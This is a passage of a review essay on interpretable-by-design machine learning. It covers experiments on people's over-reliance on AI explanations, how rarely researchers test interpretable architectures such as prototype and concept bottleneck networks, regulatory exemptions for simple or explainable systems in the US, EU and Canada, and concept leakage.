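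Explanations that make checking easy can help people catch errors. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five experiments in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. The explanations accompanied the advice and did not show the workings of a real model, so the study concerns explanations in general, not interpretable design.

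On easy mazes, explanations did not reduce over-reliance. On harder mazes, people who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the advice. Explanations helped more when they were easier to follow, and over-reliance also fell when a correct answer paid more.

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue from this that over-reliance is a choice people make by weighing the effort of checking an answer against the ease of accepting it. On this view, many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. For example, someone who guesses the calories in a meal from a photograph gains little from an AI that lists its calorie estimate for each ingredient, because those estimates are just as hard to judge.

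The same argument helps explain the results for flats. Visible weights make it very easy to check that the model did its sum correctly, but they do little to help someone judge whether a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms is worth $1.5 million, because that depends on something the sum leaves out. A readable model makes errors easier to catch only if what people can read bears on the error. In the pneumonia model it did, because the fault was in the asthma rule itself and a doctor could recognise the rule as dangerous. Pay may also have mattered, since the people pricing flats received a fixed fee of between $1 and $2.50 however well they did, and so had little reason to double-check.

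The evidence on interactive tools is discouraging so far, although they might make checking even easier. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) notes that both ordinary dashboards and chat assistants have led people to accept recommendations too readily, which agrees with the 2024 results for dashboards.

### From participants to auditors

Professional auditors differ from these participants in skill, motives and what they can do. Studies of skilled people suggest that expertise changes the mistakes people make more than it prevents them. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists explore data on Titanic passengers using SHAP. The novices tended to treat SHAP's charts as the truth about the model. The experts relied on the charts less, asked what the data were for and often ran their own analyses.

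The experts got 74% right on ten questions about the model and the novices got 81%, a difference that could easily be chance in so small a sample. "Expert" is a relative term here, because the label depended mainly on a test of AI knowledge and nobody in the study was over 30.

Because SHAP is a post-hoc method, these results provide little direct evidence about models that are interpretable by design, though one result may point to an advantage of such models. Several experts noticed odd outputs and blamed SHAP when the fault lay in the data or the model, and only two correctly told the problems apart. The others could not have made quite the same mistake with an additive model, because the curve is part of the model and a strange curve has to come from the data or the training. Their confusion illustrates Rudin's complaint about having two models to debug. Naqvi and colleagues did not test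 whether it would go away with an additive model.

The evidence from medicine also concerns explanations. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used a biased AI that explained its output, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. This figure combines the effects of the bad advice and the explanations, so it does not show that the explanations did harm. But the study shows that professional training is not enough to make people notice a fault that an explanation might have revealed.

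The difference in task between these participants and auditors probably matters more than the difference in skill. Participants in most of these experiments were trying to predict a price or answer questions about a model, whereas an auditor sets out to find errors. Participants noticed a problem far more often when a red message or a pointed question directed them to it. A list of unusual cases directs an auditor in a similar way, so an auditor who works from one should lose little or nothing by seeing the weights. But an auditor who reads through a model and approves it if nothing looks wrong is more like the data scientists who explained away the jump at age 38.

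Auditors can also run cases they choose through a model, which the people pricing flats could not do. None of these experiments gave professional auditors both a readable and a hidden version of the same model, let them test it freely, and counted the faults they found. The size of the laboratory effects is therefore a poor guide to the size of any effect in an audit. The experiments are probably a better guide to how auditors' attention might fail, since both members of the public and data scientists overlooked faults in plain view.

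The order in which people work may also affect how many errors they catch. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people make their own prediction before seeing the model's. They also suggest that software flag unusual cases and hide the model's workings until someone asks to see them. An auditor following this approach would choose the test cases and work out the right answers before looking inside the model, so that its reasoning would not influence those answers.

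Reading a model would still help, because it can show where the model is likely to fail. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used their own model in this way. They saw that it added $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the size of the flat, and invented a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms to exploit the fault. Seeing the model's weights made participants worse at catching the error, but the researchers say that such a case would have been harder to find with an opaque model.

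## How much testing researchers give to interpretable architectures

The people who overlooked errors in those experiments were each examining one model, whereas researchers first choose which architectures to attack and stress-test. If the label "interpretable" discourages them from testing an architecture, published attacks should be rarer for interpretable architectures than for comparable opaque ones. No systematic review, paper count or audit register appears to make this comparison, so there is no direct evidence for or against the claim.

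### What a fair count would need

A raw count of attacks would be misleading because ordinary deep networks run in far more products than prototype networks do, so they would attract more attacks even if researchers were equally suspicious of both. A fair count would compare architectures of similar age, deployment and stakes, and adjust for how many researchers work on each. It would also include failed attacks, because otherwise an architecture that resists attack can look like one that nobody has tried to break. Some tests also suit only some models; for example, there is little point in testing whether a rule list uses its rules.

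Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced a way of explaining machine learning models. They labelled each paper by whether the interpretability was built in or post-hoc, and recorded how the explanations were tested. The dataset is public, so someone could compare testing rates for the two kinds. The comparison would exclude papers after 2020 and would cover only tests of explanations, not attacks on the models' predictions.

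Excluding surveys, *This looks like what?* found 48 papers on part-prototype networks at leading venues between 2019 and 2025. Three of them (6%) were analysis papers, and the rest were about methods. In Nauta and colleagues' wider collection of 361 explainability papers, 49 (14%) applied or evaluated existing methods without introducing a new one. This rough comparison hints that prototype networks get less checking, but three papers are so few that the difference could be due to chance. The 14% also includes papers that applied a method without evaluating it, and the wider collection includes some interpretable designs.

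### How soon the attacks came

Baniecki and Biecek write that researchers have studied the vulnerabilities of post-hoc explanations "more extensively" than those of interpretable models. They know the research on post-hoc vulnerabilities well, having published a review of it. For interpretable networks, they name five hostile tests from 2021 to 2024. The gap is wider when compared with attacks on ordinary networks' predictions, which date from 2014 and had extensive benchmarks by 2019. But Baniecki and Biecek do not count papers systematically, and they have a reason to stress how few attacks on interpretable networks came before, because they are presenting new ones.

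Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash had already attacked two self-explaining designs in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) when, in 2021, Hoffmann and colleagues described themselves as, to the best of their knowledge, the first to question whether built-in interpretability makes a network safer.

Zheng and colleagues tested a self-explaining neural network, which computes its output as f(x) = θ(x)ᵀh(x). Here h(x) measures how strongly each readable concept appears in the image x, and θ(x) gives the weight of each concept. The network's designers had required the weights, but not the concepts, to stay stable under small changes to the image. Zheng and colleagues therefore searched for small changes that would alter h(x) without changing the predicted label. They could make the concepts for a handwritten 9 resemble those for a 2 while the network still classified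 the image as a 9. Their attack also worked on PrototypeDL, which compares whole images with learned prototypes.

Specialists missed this paper, which suggests that anyone who counts attacks from reference lists will find too few. Missing it also changes the apparent delay between an architecture's proposal and the first attack on it.

| Design | Proposed | Early hostile test | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
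| Several post-hoc explanation methods | 2014–2017 | 2018 | 1–4 |
| Self-explaining neural networks | 2018 | 2019 | 1 |
| PrototypeDL | 2018 | 2019 | 1 |
| ProtoPNet | 2018 | 2021 | 3 |
| Concept bottleneck models | 2020 | 2023 | 3 |

The first three rows use dates from Zheng and colleagues, and the hostile tests in the last two come from Baniecki and Biecek. Each gap is an upper limit because earlier tests may exist. The last row counts only attacks that alter the input image, so it excludes earlier work on leakage, such as the remedy Havasi and colleagues published in 2022.

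Judging by these dates, researchers took no longer to attack interpretable designs than to attack post-hoc methods. But the table covers only a few designs and doesn't show how much testing followed the first attack. Baniecki and Biecek see the shortfall in that later testing.

### Checks that builders leave out

Attacks usually come from critics, but routine testing depends on the people who propose and adapt the models. Several recent papers criticize gaps in this testing.

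Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, report that earlier evaluations had not systematically checked whether a model's accuracy depends on which concepts it uses. To check this, a researcher replaces the relevant concepts with irrelevant ones, retrains the model and compares the accuracy. If the accuracy hardly changes, it probably doesn't depend on the named concepts. Some recent designs stay above 85% accurate on a 100-category image task even when their "concepts" are random strings of letters. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that others had documented related problems, but they object that the comparison never became standard practice.

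Debot and Marra make a similar complaint about side channels. They say that researchers had never quantified how much interpretability a side channel costs, and that most evaluations still focused on accuracy. Expense is unlikely to be the reason. Their own test of switching the side channel off can run on data the researchers already have. By the statistical bound they use, a thousand test cases are enough to estimate the share of unchanged predictions to within about four percentage points with 95% confidence. (Their worked example gives two points, which is too narrow.)

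Both papers offer a remedy for the gap they describe, which is some incentive to overstate it. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) provide a count in *Deep Prototype Learning*, a review of medical imaging. They found 486 studies that used prototypes and analysed 101 in depth. Most of the 101 used prototypes for purposes other than explanation, such as learning from few labelled images. Only 26 gave explicit explanations based on parts of images or on past cases, and only four of the 26 tested whether those explanations were faithful to the model.

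The other 22 studies may still have been careful about other kinds of testing. To enter the in-depth group, studies of classification and segmentation, the two most common tasks, had to report what happened when the researchers removed or altered the prototype component. That test shows whether prototypes improve performance, but not whether the picture a doctor sees is the reason for the diagnosis. The same entry rules excluded most studies that only applied an existing design to a new organ or dataset, so the count is weak evidence of how thorough the testing is in those studies.

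Four in 26 may not be unusual for explainability research. Nauta and colleagues found that 58% of papers introducing a method measured some quality of its explanations, while 33% relied entirely on hand-picked examples. The papers that measured quality usually covered only one or two of twelve desirable properties. They more often checked whether explanations matched people's expectations than whether they were true to the model.

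In the test in the review best suited to built-in explanations, the researcher scrambles the explanation inside the model and checks whether the output changes, as it should if the model uses the explanation. Nauta and colleagues list only two papers out of 361 that did this, and only five that used a related check, in which the researcher scrambles the model's weights and looks for a change in the explanation. Researchers may have tested faithfulness in other ways, such as deleting the inputs that an explanation marks as important, which was much more common.

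### Tests with people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report the lowest figure for tests with people. They searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. In 253 of these, the title or abstract contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". They read those 253 and judged that 128 had tested a method with people, or 0.7% of the 18,254.

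This figure is best read as a minimum. Suh and colleagues' search paired words such as "user" and "human" with words such as "experiment", "test", "trial" and "feedback", but not with "study", so it would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". Nauta and colleagues, who read the papers in their sample, found user studies in 22%. That is probably too high for the whole field, because their sample contained only new methods at leading conferences, whereas Suh and colleagues also included papers from less selective venues. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would leave the figure at 7%, but the 22% result suggests that the error could be larger, at least for new methods.

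Tests with experts in the relevant field are rarer. Nauta and colleagues found that 23% of the user studies involved such experts, or about 5% of all the papers. Suh and colleagues add that 13 of their 128 papers omitted the number of participants, and that some evaluations only asked participants whether they found the method explainable.

A test's result can depend on how realistic the test is. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated an earlier study in which three professional analysts looked for fraud in online purchases. In the earlier study, post-hoc explanations had appeared to make the analysts more accurate. But half of the transactions were fraudulent, and every mistake was treated as equally costly.

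The repeat used the same analysts and new transactions, of which a realistic 15% were fraudulent. It measured the revenue that wrong decisions would lose, and analysts could pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague. It also included sham explanations that named random features. Analysts lost 8.9% of the possible revenue with the model's score alone, 9.0% with the sham explanations, and between 9.7% and 11.6% with real ones. Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that the explanations helped.

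They also criticise user studies in general for relying on simplified tasks and participants without relevant expertise, and they cite the flat-price experiments as an example. Because they tested post-hoc methods, their results don't show how well interpretable models work, but they do show that weak testing is not limited to interpretable design.

### Whether the label is to blame

Some researchers treat the "interpretable by design" label as a substitute for testing. Suh and colleagues list several reasons why papers had no test with people. One is that the paper claims its method is explainable by design and so needs no such test. Nauta and colleagues found the same argument in papers that took no measurements of their explanations. This is the most direct evidence that the label reduces testing, because it comes from researchers' own stated reasons. Neither review includes a count of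 how often researchers give this reason. Suh and colleagues also found papers that skipped the test because their explanations were concise or in plain language and so seemed obviously clear.

Building an explanation into a model is a weak reason to test the model less, because it does not ensure that readers understand the explanation. Involving experts in the design does not ensure this either. Suh and colleagues cite research in which experts were badly overconfident about how well they understood explanation methods they had helped create.

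A simpler explanation for the small number of attacks is that few people work on these architectures. *This looks like what?* screened 1,395 papers that cited ProtoPNet and kept the 53 that were about such models and had appeared at one of 17 leading venues. The number published at those venues each year rose until 2023 and then fell. A research area that small will produce few attacks, whatever its researchers believe about interpretability.

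The size of the research area does not explain why people who have already built a model skip a check that takes little work. The area is also not shrinking everywhere. In medical imaging, where mistakes can harm patients, Le and colleagues counted 42 prototype studies in 2023, 79 in 2024 and 129 in 2025, though many of these use prototypes for reasons other than interpretability.

Critics may also have caught up by now. Leakage in concept bottleneck models has its own literature, with information-theoretic measures, benchmarks and papers such as *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025). The criticism is established enough to have drawn a reply, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026). *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) examines the models' practical value. For prototype networks, *Comprehensive Evaluation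 of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) describes scores for the consistency and stability of prototypes, as well as HIVE, a framework for testing explanations with people.

Researchers now have tests and published criticism, but the people who build the models seem slow to use them. In March 2026, Tapli and colleagues were still asking for a basic comparison of concept sets. The review by Le and colleagues runs to November of that year, but some of its 26 explanatory studies are several years old, so the figure of four may understate how often the newest ones test for faithfulness.

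The evidence better supports a general weakness in how researchers test explanations than a special neglect of interpretable architectures. Calling a model interpretable probably makes the weakness worse by giving some researchers a reason to skip tests, but nobody has measured by how much. A hospital considering a prototype network can find published tests suited to that design, but it would have to ask whether anyone had run them on the model it plans to buy.

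## Laws and rules that ask less of simple or explainable systems

Regulators require tests of many AI systems, but some official rules require less when a system is explainable, when it is simple, or when people wrote its decision rules by hand. Such provisions appear in the European Union's AI Act and in the regulation of American medical software, Canadian government services and American banking. A system that avoids checks under one of them may still face checks under another law.

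### Clinical software that a doctor can review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device, so its maker may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it. Under a law of 13 December 2016, some software that advises health professionals does not count as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the four conditions such software must meet. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information and advise a health professional, not a patient. The maker must also intend it to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

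The FDA's current guidance on clinical decision support software dates from 29 January 2026. It made a minor correction to the 6 January version, which had replaced one from 2022. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, mentions critics who thought the 2022 version had added conditions with no basis in the statute. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA issued the January revision without seeking public comment and that the agency's commissioner presented it as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation".

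Makers can meet the review condition largely through disclosure. The FDA recommends that they identify the inputs, explain in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, describe the data and clinical studies, and flag missing values for each patient. This advice applies "regardless of the complexity of the software", so a neural network could qualify. The FDA also says a doctor will understand a recommendation better after seeing how the logic applied to the patient. That favours readable models, but the FDA does not ask for interpretability by design.

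In one FDA example, a program reads a patient's records, including the latest mammography report, and lists follow-up options for the doctor. Its makers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The FDA treats it as a device because the makers do not adequately disclose which information it takes from the records, how independent the validation data were, or which variables influenced a recommendation. The program meets the other three conditions, so its makers could apparently take it out of device regulation by supplying these details, without changing its error rate.

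The software would then not need FDA review before sale, but some protections would remain. After notice and a period for comment, the government can bring excluded software back under the device rules if the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The law also requires the health secretary to publish reports on excluded software, as the FDA explains in one of them. Injured patients can still sue for negligence.

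This exemption shifts the job of checking from the agency to the doctor. It depends on whether the maker intends to make that checking possible, not on whether the doctor does it. The study of 457 clinicians gives some reason to doubt that doctors will, since explanations did not help the clinicians recognise a biased AI. The FDA acknowledges automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, but addresses it mainly by withholding the exemption from software for urgent decisions. For example, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The rules do apply if the same software predicts trouble within the next 24 hours.

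Urgency makes review harder, but the people who overlooked faults in apartment prices and census charts were not working in emergencies. A developer could test its software with doctors to find out whether they catch its errors, but the FDA says only that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases.

The exemption also doesn't cover the designs whose readable parts are most open to question. Software that analyses medical images still counts as a device, so being interpretable doesn't exempt a concept bottleneck model that grades knee x-rays or a prototype network that assesses breast lesions. Only systems that work from a patient's records, such as scorecards and additive models, could benefit, and these normally do use the structure they display.

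### Rules that people write themselves

The EU's AI Act applies only to what it defines as an AI system, one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Recital 12, which explains the definition, excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and the definition has applied since 2 February 2025.

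The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), adopted on 29 July, exclude several kinds of software from the Act's definition, including spreadsheets, database filters and chess programs that search for moves using fixed rules of thumb. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. They also exclude any system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". The examples given are modest, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, but the wording could cover much more.

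A system can fall under the Act even if people wrote all its rules. The Commission counts early medical expert systems as AI because the software draws its own conclusions by chaining facts and rules together, even though human experts supplied the knowledge. A fixed procedure that only carries out its author's instructions is not AI.

It is harder to tell whether the Act covers logistic regression, which many credit and medical scores use. The Commission names it in a passage that excludes systems for improving or speeding up mathematical optimisation. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, a critique from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argues that logistic regression stays within the Act when officials use it to decide who is eligible for public assistance. This reading is better because the Commission limits the exclusion to systems that improve computational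 performance, and it lists supervised learning, which includes fitted regressions, among the techniques that make a system AI. But a company could also try to use the sentence about simple predictors to escape the Act by showing that its model does no better than a crude rule, even though poor performance would be a weak reason to check a model less.

Suppose a benefits office uses a scorecard to decide who is eligible for support. If officials chose the points themselves, the card is probably outside the Act. If an algorithm learned the same points from past cases, the card is an AI system, and the Act treats assessing eligibility for essential public assistance as a high-risk use. Only the learned card would be subject to the Act's duties on data quality, technical documentation and human oversight, even though both cards make the same decisions and the same mistakes.

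The difference in origin matters somewhat. A learned card can inherit bias from past decisions, and a check of the training data might reveal it. But officials can be biased too, and they may have chosen their points without comparing them with any data. The learned card at least comes with records that someone could have used to measure its errors.

The office would still have to obey data protection law when using the hand-written card, because that law covers personal data regardless of the software that processes it. The law also restricts significant decisions that a machine makes alone. These protections help people challenge decisions, but they don't amount to a testing programme.

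For now, the two cards face more similar legal requirements than the definition of an AI system suggests. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems but did not change that definition. The requirements will diverge when those duties begin to apply.

The same law contains a narrower exemption that makes more sense. If developers build a high-risk AI system without training a model, as they might with an expert system, the Act's data-quality rules apply only to the data they use for testing, since there is no training data to check.

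### Points for being hard to explain

Canadian federal departments that plan to automate administrative decisions must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, at the start of design and again before the system goes into use. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated on 28 May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points in total. A project's percentage score places it in one of four levels, from little to very high impact, and higher levels bring more duties.

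One question in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) is whether the process "will be difficult to interpret or to explain". An explainable system therefore avoids a penalty but earns no credit. The penalty can't be large, because all the questions about the algorithm, including those on secrecy and whether it keeps learning in use, are together worth at most 15 points, or 9% of the total. Questions about the decision's impact and the data account for 107 points. Each level spans about 25% of the scale, so even all 15 points could move a project up by only one level, and only if it was already near a boundary.

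Departments themselves answer the question of whether a system is difficult to explain. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* covers a prototype assistant that helps staff clear a backlog of pay cases. The department answered "No" and scored zero points on that question, explaining that the assistant compares records with approved procedures and shows staff the steps behind each recommendation. But it also listed image recognition and content generation among the assistant's capabilities, and developers commonly use neural networks for both. A yes-or-no answer can't establish whether showing the steps makes such a system easy to explain or only makes it look that way.

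The scoring instructions make this weakness worse. A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. If nobody in the department knows whether a system is hard to explain, the system gets the same score as one that is easy to explain.

The pay assistant scored 54 for risk. A 15% deduction for precautions lowered the score to 46, which is in Level II. At that level, the department must obtain and publish a review by an outside or otherwise qualified expert, or describe the system in a peer-reviewed journal. It must also post a plain-language notice and tell anyone refused a benefit why, including the main factors behind the decision. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an employment insurance system show fewer requirements at Level I. That system needed no peer review or notice, and a general explanation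 of common results could replace individual explanations.

A system with a low score may not need an independent review, but departments must still, at every level, consult their lawyers, test the system, monitor its outcomes and give people a way to challenge decisions.

Canada also sets the scope of its rules differently from the EU. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems ranging from fixed if-then rules to advanced AI, if they replace or assist human judgement in a decision about a client. It excludes plain calculations and criteria already set out in legislation, such as a minimum age of 18. The directive would cover the benefits office's hand-written scorecard, because officials used their judgement to choose the points.

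### Bank models that are not complex enough

On 17 April 2026, American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that applies statistical, economic or financial theories. It excludes "simple arithmetic calculations" and fixed, rule-based processes whose design does not rely on such theories. The 2011 definition did not include the word "complex".

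Within the guidance, the regulators also regard more complex models as inherently riskier and expect banks to test them more rigorously. Besides complexity, they consider how much money or how many decisions depend on a model, and what the bank uses it for. For an unimportant model, a bank can just record that it exists, monitor its performance and note what would make it important.

A bank might refuse to lend to anyone with two missed payments in the past year because a manager once thought this prudent. The rule involves no statistical theory, so it is not a model under this guidance. The guidance therefore does not prompt the bank to validate the rule before using it, compare its results with what borrowers later did, or have independent experts challenge it. A scorecard that analysts fitted to repayment records does rest on statistics, but adding up its points is simple arithmetic, and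 the regulators do not say how complex a method must be to count as a model. Banks could reasonably disagree about whether the scorecard qualifies.

The guidance is only advice, even for the systems it covers. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, confirms that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for ignoring the guidance. It also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. Supervisors can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law, and the regulators expect banks to choose suitable controls for tools the guidance leaves out.

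The regulators also excluded generative AI from the guidance because it is new and changing fast. The guidance therefore omits some of the most opaque systems a bank might use as well as some of the most readable, so it is hard to see the exclusion of simple rules as a reward for being explainable. The regulators seem to have wanted guidance for conventional statistical models, and simple rules fell outside it.

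### A duty with no discount

Under US federal credit law, a lender that refuses an application has to give the applicant the specific main reasons, or say that the applicant can ask for them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The duty is the same whether the refusal came from a manager's rule, a fitted scorecard or a neural network, though the reasons are easier to find in a readable system.

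Applicants also have a strong motive to check the reasons they are given. An applicant told they were refused for two missed payments can point out that one was somebody else's. But an applicant can't tell how many people the same rule has turned away who would have repaid. A bank could give every applicant an accurate reason for years without learning that number for the manager's rule.

The UK's safeguards for fully automated decisions work in a similar way. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, organisations must be open with the people affected and let them request human intervention and contest the decision.

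### Transparency, simplicity and authorship

The table compares how each rule, in its own field, would treat three systems: a scorecard whose points people chose, an identical scorecard that an algorithm learned, and a deep network.

| Rule | Points chosen by people | Same points learned from data | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical software | Exempt if a doctor can review the basis and the other conditions hold | Same | Same |
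| EU AI Act | Probably outside | Inside, unless it counts as a simple predictor | Inside |
| Canadian assessment | Covered if the points reflect judgement | Covered | Covered, with more points if hard to explain |
| US bank guidance | Outside if no statistical, economic or financial theory lies behind it | Covered if complex enough | Covered, unless generative or agentic |
| US credit refusals | Reasons required | Reasons required | Reasons required |

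The American medical exemption depends mainly on transparency. To qualify, a maker has to provide information that could expose a fault, including the results of validation studies. The exemption's weakness is that it relies on busy doctors to use that information.

An exemption for simple systems requires nothing from their makers. It is easiest to justify for a system as small as the Broward County rule list, but even then an examiner would have to measure the errors.

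Human authorship is the weakest of the three grounds for lighter requirements. It shows who is responsible for a rule and lets others ask them why they chose it. But it can also mean that nobody has the data to measure the rule's errors easily.

### Whether simple systems deserve less checking

Defenders of lighter rules usually argue that regulators have limited staff and should focus on the greatest risks. In a checklist on human oversight of automated decisions, the EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2026), accepts that lower-risk uses may justify lighter approaches. Simple systems also have fewer parts that can go wrong, and a reviewer can find a programming error in three rules faster than in a million lines of code.

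This is a good argument for matching scrutiny to risk, but risk depends on more than complexity. A hand-written benefits rule that was wrong in 1% of 500,000 claims would make 5,000 mistakes, while a neural network that was wrong in 4% of 10,000 claims would make 400. Australia's Robodebt scheme used only arithmetic to raise unlawful debts against benefit recipients, by averaging their annual incomes.

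The order of a rule's tests therefore matters. Under the bank guidance, a bank considers how much depends on a tool only if it has first decided that the tool is a model. The manager's rule about missed payments could decide every loan the bank makes without the bank ever having to consider how much depends on it. The AI Act has the same problem, because a scorecard's high-risk use counts only after officials establish that the scorecard is an AI system. Canada's approach is closer to what the defence recommends. The first test is whether a system affects a decision about a person, and the consequences then count for far more than the algorithm.

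Regulators who have to ration effort also have better reason to drop some checks than others. They can reasonably skip a search for hidden features in a scorecard that has none, but the scorecard's simplicity is no reason to skip measuring its errors. The EU's rule for untrained systems and the duties Canada imposes at every level are both consistent with this distinction.

Rationing scrutiny also works only if regulators can notice when they have misclassified a system. The American medical law provides for this by requiring reports on excluded software and allowing regulators to bring products back under regulation. Tools outside the AI Act or the bank guidance need not appear in the registers or inventories those rules call for, so regulators have no routine way to compare them with regulated systems. Regulators are likely to learn of a bad exempt system only after it has harmed enough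 people to cause a lawsuit or a public inquiry.

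## Whether concept bottleneck models use their concepts

The American exemption for medical software assumes that a doctor can review the basis for a recommendation. Concept bottleneck models compute their answers from named concepts, which a doctor could review. This review helps only if the answer depends on the concepts and the concepts match their names. Researchers have tested both conditions, mostly on images, and many models fail at least one.

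### Correcting a concept

A radiologist using Koh and colleagues' arthritis model can correct a mistaken concept and get a new grade. Researchers call such corrections interventions, and they are a major reason for building these models. Interventions can also test whether a model uses its concepts, because correcting the concepts should improve an answer that depends on them.

Correcting a model's concepts sometimes makes it much more accurate. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) trained models to identify 200 bird species from photographs labelled with 112 concepts, such as wing colour. A standard model identified 67% of the test birds, and 77% when Park supplied the true values of the five concepts it had predicted with the least confidence. In Park's own design, correcting one concept also updates related ones, since a bird with a black crown probably has a black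 throat too. Five corrections raised that model's accuracy from 72% to 97%.

These results overstate how well the method works, because Park prepared the labels as Koh and colleagues had, giving every photograph of a species the same concept values. A "correction" therefore supplies the textbook description of the species, including features the photograph may not show. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) instead used the raw labels for individual photographs of 25 species. Correcting every concept raised accuracy from 40% to 71%, a large gain that still left many errors. On images of skin lesions, for which clinicians had labelled seven concepts, accuracy at recognising melanoma rose from 69% to 84%.

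Skirzyński and colleagues also built an artificial task so that they would know the true rule connecting concepts to answers. Models had to sort pictures of cartoon robots into two types by features such as head shape, feet and knees. An opaque network got 88% right. A standard concept bottleneck model got 84.5% right unaided and 92% with every concept corrected. Because real experts make mistakes, they also tested corrections from a simulated expert who judged each concept correctly only 80% of the time. The model's accuracy reached 88.6% with at most one correction per robot, but fell to 86% when the expert could correct every concept. A language model with about the same overall accuracy as the expert helped much less, because its errors were concentrated on the robots' knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

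Concepts can also help without any corrections if they divide a task into natural parts. In a second artificial task, models checked completed Sudoku boards, with one concept for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks. They had to be 99% accurate on the boards they judged and could pass the rest to a person. The standard concept bottleneck model judged 80% of the boards and the opaque network only 3%. Skirzyński and colleagues expect a similar benefit in checking official forms, which must also meet many separate conditions to be valid.

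Much less of the evidence comes from medicine than from the bird photographs. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers published since 2020 and found that 72 used the photographs and six used the knee x-rays. For half of the ten most common datasets, they saw no clear practical purpose in correcting a concept.

### Scores that carry more than their names

Researchers define leakage using mutual information, I, which measures how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A concept leaks when the model's value for it, Ĉ, gives more information about the correct answer, Y, than the true concept, C, does, that is, when I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y).

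Graded scores make this easy. As an invented example, suppose arthritis has four equally common grades and bone spurs appear only in the two worst.

| Severity grade | Bone spur present (C) | Model's bone spur score (Ĉ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.1 |
| 2 | No | 0.3 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.7 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.9 |

Picking out one of four equally common grades takes two bits of information. Knowing whether there is a spur provides one bit, because it halves the possibilities, while the score provides both, because each grade has its own score. Yet anyone who checks the concept by rounding the score to yes or no will find it right every time.

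This extra information makes corrections risky. If a doctor confirms that a grade 3 patient has the spur, the value changes from 0.7 to 1. The final step has learned that values near 0.9 mean grade 4, so it now gives the patient the wrong grade.

Leakage can happen even if nobody trains the concept scores to carry extra information. For example, a detector may give less certain scores for small spurs, and small spurs may go with milder disease, so the scores would also carry information about severity. Training the concepts and the answer together makes leakage more likely, because any extra information in the scores then improves the model's performance in training.

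According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, two groups drew attention to the problem in 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues mapped which parts of an image influenced each concept score, and found that a score can be accurate without depending only on the features that define the concept. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that graded scores let the final step use information about other concepts or the answer itself.

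*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) measures leakage by its effect on accuracy. The limit is the highest accuracy achievable from the true concepts, and any accuracy above it counts as leakage. For example, if the only relevant concept is "top", a model has no legitimate way to distinguish a T-shirt from a pullover. This measure is easy to understand, but it can miss leakage in a model that also makes mistakes about its concepts, because the mistakes can bring its accuracy back below the limit. It also doesn't suit models with side channels, which are designed to exceed the limit.

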